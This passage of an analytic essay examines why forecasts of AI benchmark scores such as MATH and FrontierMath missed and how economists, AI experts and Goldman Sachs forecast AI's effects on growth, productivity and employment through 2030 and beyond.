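Contestants had no trend on MATH to work from, but they could have looked at how quickly scores rose on other new tests. The same reader suggested LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage. The best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, which is very close to the gain on MATH. The reader chose this example after seeing the MATH result, so it is weak evidence by itself. However, Steinhardt's group saw the same pattern of huge early gains followed by slower ones in a 2021 chart covering many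 datasets.

A history like this justifies a higher median and a much wider range. The reader thought that even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance.

Forecasts of MATH scores became more accurate as results accumulated, as we would expect if the early errors came from having too few past scores to show a trend. In the second round, the median forecasts from Metaculus and Steinhardt were within about 5 points of the result. Contestants also missed by less on MMLU, which already had a few more results than MATH by 2021.

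FrontierMath seems to be an exception. It was a new test with a record score of 2%, yet the AI Digest group's median forecast was almost exactly right. Even forecasters who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were only about 30% too low, which implies a forecast of around 28% and an expected gain of about 3 in log-odds. By then they had watched AI systems master several tests in a few years, so they could draw on that history even though FrontierMath had none of its own. This makes the lack of a trend the best-supported explanation for the first MATH miss and suggests that forecasters can learn to correct for it.

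### Problems that are hard for people

People also find the MATH benchmark hard. Steinhardt was surprised by the forecast that AI would score 52% in 2025, partly because he thought most people would score below 50%. Forecasters who assume that AI will struggle with whatever people find difficult are likely to be too pessimistic about tests that are hard for people and too optimistic about tests that are easy for them.

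Several results are consistent with forecasters relying too much on how hard a task is for people. At least one critic dismissed MATH as far too hard for AI, and some AI Digest respondents cited Cybench's difficulty to explain forecasts that turned out too low. By contrast, the 2021 contestants were slightly too optimistic about AI recognizing altered photographs, which people do easily. Cotra's milestones for 2026 showed the same contrast between olympiad mathematics and planning a child's birthday party.

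OSWorld and FrontierMath do not fit the pattern of forecasters underestimating AI on tasks that are hard for people. OSWorld's tasks are simple for people, but the median forecast was 12.6 points too low. The forecasters predicted FrontierMath scores well, even though its problems are extremely hard.

The MATH paper found that problems harder for people were only sometimes harder for models. The best model scored 8.8% on precalculus and 8.3% on prealgebra, although students normally find prealgebra much easier. But models scored up to 15% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, well above their overall average. Human difficulty therefore helps somewhat in predicting which problems AI will solve first, but it is a poor way to predict when AI will solve the rest.

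### Work aimed at a published test

A published benchmark gives AI companies a target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score so highly that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds more saturation on older benchmarks and attributes it partly to repeated work on the same test. Keeping the questions private made no consistent difference once the researchers accounted for the benchmarks' age, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation. But AI has also improved generally since the older tests were released, and the comparison does not fully separate that progress from work aimed at the test.

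If forecasters ignored companies' efforts to raise scores on the tests they cared about, their forecasts should have been too low for those tests and closer for the others. This matches the results of the 2021 contest, in which scores on MATH and MMLU rose far faster than the contestants expected, while robustness improved more slowly than expected.

In 2022, Steinhardt tried to account for research effort by counting papers. He found six major language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next year is e<sup>−1.7</sup>, or 18%. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for papers aimed at mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. His forecast for the MATH benchmark was close, though he also used several other methods.

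By 2025 many AI Digest respondents considered companies' incentives, but the group's median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Ignoring companies' efforts may explain some of the 2021 errors, but not errors by people who had considered those efforts.

### From exposure to job loss

Predictions of job loss require more steps than predictions of test scores. Suppose that AI could speed up half of all working hours. These invented numbers show how that might affect employment:

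| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that AI could speed up | 50% | 50% of hours exposed |
| Share of those hours in which people use AI | 40% | 20% of hours affected |
| Time saved in those hours | 25% | 5% less labor needed |
| Share of the saving that extra demand absorbs | Three fifths | 2% fewer jobs |

A headline saying that half of all work is exposed to AI could be correct even if employment fell by only 2%. Reading the exposure figure as a forecast of job loss would then overestimate the loss by a factor of 25.

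But the result is also very sensitive to the assumptions. If people use AI in 80% of the exposed hours, if it saves half their time in those hours, and if extra demand absorbs only a fifth of the saving, then 16% of jobs disappear. None of these assumptions is absurd, which is one reason well-informed people can disagree so widely about employment even when they agree about what AI can do.

Recent research has tested some of these steps. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimated how much time AI could save on every task in the US government's database of occupations. They had a language model simulate a worker doing each task with a chatbot, then compared the time for each step with and without it. They estimate that AI could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. (This has nothing to do with Frey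 and Osborne's 47%, which was a share of jobs.)

People rarely used Anthropic's Claude for 79% of the tasks where substantial time savings were predicted. Apart from physical work and other things a chatbot can't do, the main obstacles were privacy rules and company systems that the chatbot couldn't access. The gap between predicted savings and actual use may be smaller than it looks, because some of these workers could be using another company's AI and simulated workers may save more time than real ones.

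Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* defines "observed exposure", which counts the tasks that AI could speed up and that people already use it for at work, with more weight on automated use. Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, so even a measure based on actual use did not predict job losses by early 2026.

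The Danish chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their total time, which is a more realistic figure than the 12.5% saved in the invented example by people who use AI for all their exposed work. If 40% of workers saved 3% each, the economy would need 1.2% less labor, and extra demand would reduce the loss to about 0.5% of jobs. That change would be too small to see in national employment figures. Newer tools probably save more time, but the calculation shows why unemployment could easily be low in the first years of chatbots despite high exposure.

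Executives rarely publish the calculations behind warnings like Amodei's, so it's hard to know whether they left out any of these steps or included them all but used larger numbers.

### Bottlenecks

Speeding up part of a job helps less than people tend to expect. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes half of it ten times faster. That half now takes 30 minutes, but the other half still takes five hours, so the whole job is only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would be only twice as fast.

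This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate the benefit of speeding up part of a program. If the part that takes a share *f* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to hardware design. If engineers spend 20% of their time producing a design, a tool that does this 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster, and no tool for that stage could make the project more than 1.25 times faster.

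The 20% is an assumption, and *Between Spark and Silicon* also points out that stages overlap in real projects and that AI may speed up checking and debugging too. If AI made 90% of a job ten times faster, the whole job would be 5.3 times faster. Gains can therefore stay modest for years and then grow quickly as AI takes over the last slow parts.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same idea to work with AI. It argues that the new part of a task is the slow part, because AI can handle the routine part but a person still has to work out the rest.

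*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy. In its model, every task is a "weak link", so even unlimited output of one task leaves total production limited by the others. When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to US history since 1950, automation speeds up growth, but remarkably slowly. Their historical data are weak, because they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated in each year, a method they themselves call a "heroic measurement". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

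If bottlenecks are important, AI should save much more time on short, self-contained tasks than on whole jobs, and researchers have found that it does. Merali's participants finished short professional tasks in roughly 45% less time, while the Danish workers saved about 3% overall. But Amdahl's law can't explain the slowdown METR measured in its first trial. Speeding up part of a job while the rest stays the same can't make the whole job slower, so any slowdown must have come from extra work, such as writing prompts and correcting the AI's code.

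### Slow reorganization and the productivity J-curve

Firms may also need to reorganize before a new technology raises productivity. They have to buy equipment, retrain staff and change how work passes from one person to another, and they get little extra output in the meantime. Productivity falls at first and rises later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve because its graph looks like the letter J.

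*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied AI use and productivity at tens of thousands of US manufacturing businesses, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. At first, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Factories that used more AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut workers. About half of the productivity loss at older factories came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

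Early adopters of AI later grew faster. Among younger factories, greater AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021.

The study covers industrial AI before ChatGPT. Chatbots need no new machinery, so their J-curve could be much shorter. The recovery may also look better than it was, because the data includes only businesses that survived. The researchers did not know exactly when each business adopted AI and could not identify when the benefits began.

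An experiment with 515 fast-growing startups gives more direct evidence that reorganization matters. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers told some of the startups how other firms had rearranged their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. Learning how to use the technology made a large difference, so access to AI had not been their main problem. The largest revenue gains were among the most successful tenth of firms, so the typical startup probably gained much less than the average.

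*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) suggests why better AI might not produce any gain until it reaches a certain level of reliability. The paper treats a job as a series of steps. If AI does one step, a person has to check the result, but if AI does several in a row, the person needs to check only the last one.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person 10 minutes, and checking takes 20 minutes however many steps the AI has done. If the AI makes a mistake on any step, it has to start again and the person has to check again. Letting AI do all five steps would then take this much of the person's time on average:

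| AI's success rate on each step | Chance that all five are right | Person's time with AI | Person's time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 119 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 80% | 33% | 61 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 59% | 34 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 77% | 26 minutes | 50 minutes |

When AI improves from 70% to 80% on a benchmark of single steps, the firm should still do everything by hand. Between 80% and 90%, AI becomes worth using and saves about a third of the time. Someone who assumed that usefulness would rise in line with benchmark scores would have overestimated it before that point and underestimated it afterwards.

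Demirer and colleagues examined data on which tasks people give to AI. They found that when two workflows had the same share of exposed steps, people used AI less in the one where those steps were scattered. The share of exposed tasks can therefore be misleading on its own. For most occupations the researchers had to ask a language model to put the tasks in order, but they found the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had documented.

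### Rising demand when costs fall

When AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy more of it. The elasticity of demand is the percentage increase in sales for each 1% fall in price. In the invented example, firms need 5% less labor for the same output. If prices also fall by 5% and the elasticity is 0.6, sales rise by 3%, which offsets about three fifths of the reduction in labor. With an elasticity of 1, employment would hardly change, and with a higher elasticity it would grow.

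That rule assumes that people do the extra work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs, so AI can also fill some of the new positions. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, but by less than one point with elasticities of 4 and 8. AI did about a third of the work in every case, so knowing that share would not have been enough to predict unemployment.

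Radiologists are an example of strong demand, since doctors ordered more scans as scans became cheaper to read. The British government may be an example of weak demand. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared job postings in the UK Civil Service before and after ChatGPT's release. Roles more exposed to AI had slightly fewer postings in the first year, though the difference was not quite statistically significant, and clearly fewer from the second year. For a typical occupation with three postings a month, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with 10.4% fewer postings.

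One possible reason is that government departments have fixed budgets and can't sell more when their costs fall. But budget cuts may also have hit office jobs harder, and those tend to be the jobs more exposed to AI, so AI may not have caused the whole decline.

### Comparing the rival explanations

There are four common explanations for why benchmark scores rose so quickly while predicted job losses did not appear. They lead to different expectations:

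| Explanation | Revenue of AI companies | Employment at firms that use AI heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks overstate how useful AI is | Slow growth | Little change |
| AI is useful but diffusion is slow | Growth as more firms adopt it | Falls first at these firms |
| AI complements workers | Fast growth | Stable or rising |
| The media report the most alarming predictions | No expectation | No expectation |

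Benchmarks give a distorted picture of work. Wan and colleagues cite research showing that about 40% of benchmarking effort concerns topics such as mathematics and programming, although the related occupations account for only 3.5% of US jobs. METR's 2025 trial also showed that a model with excellent scores could fail to save experienced programmers any time. Still, AI is probably useful in practice, since its sales grew almost fivefold in 2025 and about fourfold again by late 2026.

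Sales are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the same revenue growth can have very different value depending on running costs, competition and how many customers leave. Some firms may be paying for experiments they will later abandon.

Slow diffusion explains why AI is little used for so many exposed tasks, and the startup experiment shows that firms with access to AI can still miss most of its uses. But evidence from Denmark suggests that slow diffusion is not the only obstacle, because firms and workers that had already adopted AI did not show large effects. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, yet it ruled out effects on pay or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The updated summary of *Large Language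 Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports the same for intensive users, early adopters and workplaces that had invested heavily. In the United States, EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* compared AI adoption with changes in productivity growth by sector and found mixed results.

The Danish results fit the idea that AI complements workers. Employers gave staff new tasks, such as overseeing AI and fitting it into existing work, and some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations. The economics writer Noah Smith makes the same case for the United States in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026). He notes that the employment rate for people of prime working age was close to its record high and that software developers' share of the workforce was rising, even though AI now writes much of their code. He argues that developers have new work, such as deciding what the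 AI should build and checking the result.

Other evidence points toward displacement. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the AI startups were 25% smaller and had roughly 15% lower shares of entry-level workers and managers, but investors valued them about as highly. These firms chose to build around AI, so they may differ in other ways. Still, if they take customers from larger companies, employment could fall even if no AI startup lays anyone off. The same could be true in the experiment with 515 startups. The firms that learned to use AI better wanted as many workers as before but earned nearly twice the revenue, some of which may have come from competitors.

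Selective reporting can explain why predictions of job loss seem more extreme than registered forecasts. It can't be the full explanation, because AI companies' leaders did make the predictions, and Smith thinks they meant them. It also explains only which forecasts became well known. Any of the other three explanations could also be true.

Fast revenue growth and low layoffs together are evidence against the views that AI has little practical value and that it quickly replaces the workers whose tasks it can do. They don't show whether AI complements workers or will displace them later. Layoff figures also leave out jobs lost through weaker hiring, which accounted for 13 of the 21.6 jobs lost in the simulation with an elasticity of 1.5.

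Hiring at the heaviest users of AI would be a better test. If job losses haven't appeared because AI has spread slowly, hiring should weaken at those employers first and then elsewhere as others catch up. If AI complements workers, hiring should hold up even as people use AI for more of their work. The effect may also differ between employers. A software company with falling costs can build more products, while a government department with a fixed budget may advertise fewer jobs.

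## What economists and AI experts forecast now

AI Digest's survey covered benchmark scores and revenue, but not economic growth or employment. Karger and colleagues asked about both AI's abilities and the wider economy, so their survey will eventually show how well the same people forecast each. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (staff of AI companies and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

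The economists were not a representative sample of their profession. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3% finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous names, such as Nobel laureates. Too many of the rest were young or European, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American participants. The weighting changed most results little, but it lowered the forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress from 58% to 55%. Participants could win prizes for well-argued reasons but not for accurate forecasts.

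### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

The scenarios describe what AI will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if an AI system is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of jobs that take an expert 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
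| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Automated labs quickly improve things like solar cells | Years of research in months or days |
| Planning | Books a family vacation | Runs projects of several days, with suppliers and budgets | Runs a company like a very good chief executive |
| Household robots | Unload the dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do it in any US home at human speed | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
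| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

Forecasters estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The economists gave a 61% chance that the panel would choose either moderate or rapid progress.

### Large advances and ordinary growth

These are the economists' median forecasts for the United States around the start of 2030, first with everything considered and then under each scenario:

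| | Recent figure | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour, 2025–2029 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

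(The participation forecast under rapid progress is 59.1% in Karger and colleagues' summary, which leaves out economists whose answers for either 2030 or 2050 failed a consistency check.)

The AI experts and superforecasters also expect growth of 2.5% a year. That is higher than eight of the nine forecasts by government agencies, banks and others that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, but barely above the recent average.

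The economists' growth forecast hardly depends on how fast they expect AI to progress. Weighting their growth forecasts for the three scenarios by probability gives 0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3%, or about 2.5%. If they ruled out slow progress and kept the relative odds of the other two scenarios the same, the result would rise only to about 2.8%. If their forecasts for each scenario are sound, they could badly underestimate AI progress and still be nearly right about growth.

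The timing of the question partly explains the small difference. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so the most capable systems might not exist until the period is over. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 don't have this problem and are more surprising. If AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in that later period, and the median AI expert expects 5.3%.

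Under rapid AI progress, economists expect labor force participation to fall to 55% by 2050, compared with 59.2% under slow progress. Among about 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. But the economists expect an unemployment rate of only 6%, which excludes people who have given up looking for work.

About 23% of the economists expect growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 if AI progress is rapid. In that scenario, their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 46.6%, compared with 58% for the other economists.

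### The economists' reasons

Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. Several pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and one wrote that the typical manufacturer needed 50 years to switch to electric power. Others expected an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of AI's contribution. Some thought that shortages of energy and chips would limit growth however good the software became, since power plants and data centers take years to build.

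Forecasters who expected high growth put more weight on AI speeding up science. A few considered outcomes that growth rates can't describe. One superforecaster entered −100% as the 10th percentile of their growth forecast and gave a 40% chance of human extinction if AI reaches general human ability.

### Experience or anchoring

Forecasters may have learned that new capabilities take a long time to raise output. The record so far supports that view, because AI has improved a great deal since 2022 while US productivity growth has stayed close to its long-run average. A simple rule that assumed no change also beat most individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

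The other possibility is that they kept their forecasts too close to past growth, as some forecasters had done with past benchmark scores. The survey showed a chart of historical data beside each question, much as Hypermind's website had shown the MATH record. Karger and colleagues suggest that the charts may have lowered the forecasts, and superforecasters said they based theirs mainly on past growth.

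Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the same economists expected AI-assisted work hours to triple. They were willing to move far from a number they were shown when they saw a reason to. But even a forecast of tripling can be too low, as it was for AI revenue in 2025. Showing the charts to only half the participants would have tested for anchoring directly.

Past growth is also a safer guide than an early benchmark score. Economists have decades of growth figures, covering several major technologies, while the MATH benchmark had almost no history in 2021. Experience is therefore the better explanation for the 2030 forecasts. The forecast of 3.5% growth in the late 2040s is harder to defend from experience, because no past technology could do nearly everything that people do.

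Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the spread in the forecasts comes from disagreement about AI. They split the variance of the 2030 growth forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
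| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

So economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. The calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so it counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about economic effects. This probably changes the result little, because the growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart.

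### Whether AI is ahead of the scenarios

Programming seems to be ahead of the slow scenario, in which AI can complete half of eight-hour freelance jobs by the end of 2030. METR estimated in November that AI could already complete tasks that take people 27 hours with 50% success, though its tasks are tidier than most paid work.

The moderate scenario requires AI to be able to do almost all jobs that take up to five days, or 40 working hours. If "almost all" means 95%, and success falls with task length about as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, a system would need a 50% horizon of roughly 1,200 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach that horizon in the summer of 2028, more than two years ahead of the scenario's 2030 date. This extrapolates a long way from a short trend, but AI could still meet the 2030 date if growth slowed considerably.

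AI has gone beyond the slow scenario's "few new solutions" in mathematics, where Ajeya Cotra already judged it more or less able to produce publishable research. That progress doesn't show that AI can run the moderate scenario's automated laboratories, which also have to carry out physical experiments.

Planning looks less advanced. In the moderate scenario, AI manages suppliers and budgets for days at a time, but in August AI had still not met Cotra's birthday-party milestone. The capability forecasts may therefore prove too low for computer work whose results can be checked, and about right or too high for other work. The 2030 panel would have to make a single choice that covers both kinds of work.

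### LEAP's economic forecasts

LEAP, the monthly expert panel, gave 231 experts a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The economists' median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice the figure in the main survey, but their median growth forecast was the same, 2.5% a year. The panels contained different people, so the higher probability doesn't prove that economists had changed their minds. But the unchanged growth forecast fits the finding that economists' growth forecasts depend little on their expectations of AI.

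The median forecasts across all LEAP's experts were 2.7% for growth and 61.5% for participation. The computer scientists expected growth of 5% a year if progress is rapid, compared with 3% from the economists.

Some of the panel's answers are hard to reconcile. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, which implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Yet LEAP's experts had also given a median of 20% to the rapid scenario, which describes something similar by 2030. The definitions differ, and a panel could choose the rapid scenario as the closest match even if some details were wrong. Still, the experts' probabilities for very capable AI deserve some caution.

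LEAP's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4%, while the economists in the main survey expected 10.1%. If AI saved a quarter of the time in each assisted hour, productivity growth would be about 0.3 percentage points a year higher under the economists' forecast and about 0.7 points higher under LEAP's.

A future version of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis will show whether the economists' forecast was right. The study uses a survey of how often and for how long people use AI at work. Its estimate for late 2024 ranged from 1.3% to 5.4% of work hours, so a small change in method could affect the result almost as much as a year or two of growth in AI use.

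### Goldman Sachs on displacement

On October 22, 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over a decade. Displacement here means losing a job and having to find another, not permanent unemployment, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026).

iProUP's *Goldman Sachs estima cuántos trabajadores serán reemplazados por la IA* explains the calculation. In past data, each extra percentage point of productivity from new technology raised job destruction by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 points over the following two years. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, which gives 7.5% to 9%, so the published figure is the top of the range.

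Goldman Sachs's estimate in August 2025 was 6% to 7%. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs prevé que la IA desplace a uno de cada once* (2026) attributes most of the increase since then to a new method rather than a more pessimistic outlook. The old figure measured how many people would be unemployed at one time, while the new one counts every job destroyed over the whole period.

If 15 million workers were displaced evenly over ten years, that would be 1.5 million a year, slightly fewer than US employers lay off in an ordinary month. Even if each person spent a full year out of work, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.9 percentage points higher, consistent with Goldman's estimate of less than one point.

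A recession could change this. Goldman finds that automation destroys jobs faster in downturns, when firms try to cut costs. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs within two years and each was out of work for a year, the unemployment rate would rise by about 2.2 percentage points, not counting the recession's ordinary effects. These workers may also take longer than usual to find new jobs. According to NDTV Profit's *15 Million Jobs At Risk From AI?*, Goldman found that since 2025, job searches have lasted about a month longer for workers who lost AI-exposed jobs than for others who lost their jobs.

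Displacement is still well below the forecast's average pace of 1.5 million jobs a year. Earlier in 2026, Goldman estimated that AI was replacing about 25,000 jobs a month and adding 9,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). That is about 300,000 jobs replaced a year, a fifth of the forecast's average. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman expects no recession in 2027, so by Goldman's own reasoning the pace should stay low until at least 2028.

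The forecast also conflicts with what the economists expect. A 15% gain over ten years would add about 1.4 points a year to productivity growth, but they expect output per hour to grow hardly any faster before 2030. Both could be right only if most of the gain comes later. If AI raised productivity by 5% instead of 15%, Goldman's formula would put displacement at 3% at most.

Goldman hasn't published a rule for judging whether its forecast came true. The best available measure may be the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of displaced workers, which counted 7.4 million for 2023 to 2025. Another 1.5 million a year would raise the three-year total to about 12 million. But the survey doesn't separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to a recession. A fairer test would check, after the next recession, whether AI-exposed occupations lost more jobs than others and failed to recover them.

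Daron Acemoglu's forecast is hard to compare with Goldman's because it is for net job losses, which subtract the jobs that AI creates. He expects net losses of "less than, say, 2-4%" over five years. AI could displace 9% of workers and total employment would stay the same if it created as many jobs. Financial Express' *Will AI trigger 'job apocalypse'?* quotes Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs as expecting AI to create many new jobs.

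### Open forecasts and what will settle them

For GDP growth and participation, a result outside the economists' 80% range counts as an error. The other thresholds are reasonable but unofficial.

| Forecast | What settles it, and when | Too high if | Too low if |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts: 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours | METR's longest figure, December 31, 2026 | It stays near 3.1 hours | It passes 6 hours |
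| Economists: GDP growth of 2.5% a year | Official GDP for 2025–2029, early 2030 | Below 1.0% | Above 4.0% |
| Economists: participation of 61.0% | Official rate, January 2030 | Below 57.3% | Above 65.0% |
| Economists: unemployment of 5.0% | Official rate, January 2030 | 4% or less | Above 6% |
| AI-assisted work hours: economists 10.1%, LEAP experts 18% | St. Louis Fed study, early 2030 | Below 8% | Above 24% |
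| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% | Official monthly rate, by May 2030 | It never reaches 10% | It passes 20% |
| Economists: 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress | Expert panel, end of 2030 | The panel chooses slow | The panel chooses rapid |
| Acemoglu: net job losses below 2–4% | Employment compared with an estimate without AI, 2031 | AI adds jobs overall | Losses pass 4% |
| Goldman Sachs: up to 9% of workers displaced | Displaced-worker surveys and an estimate of AI's share, 2036 | Under half of 15 million | Over 15 million |

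Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts that can be checked much sooner, covering US growth and productivity during 2026 and the highest recurring revenue of any AI company at the end of that year. The outcomes will be known in the first months of 2027 and will show whether economists who judge growth well also underestimate AI sales.

In 2030, the panel's choice of scenario will matter as much as the GDP figure for judging the economists' forecasts. Their 80% range for growth runs from 1% to 4%, so it includes the 3.3% they expect if AI progress is rapid. Growth near 2.5% after rapid progress would mean that even economists who expected slow diffusion had overestimated its speed. Growth above 4% after only moderate progress would be good evidence that the economists had relied too much on the past.
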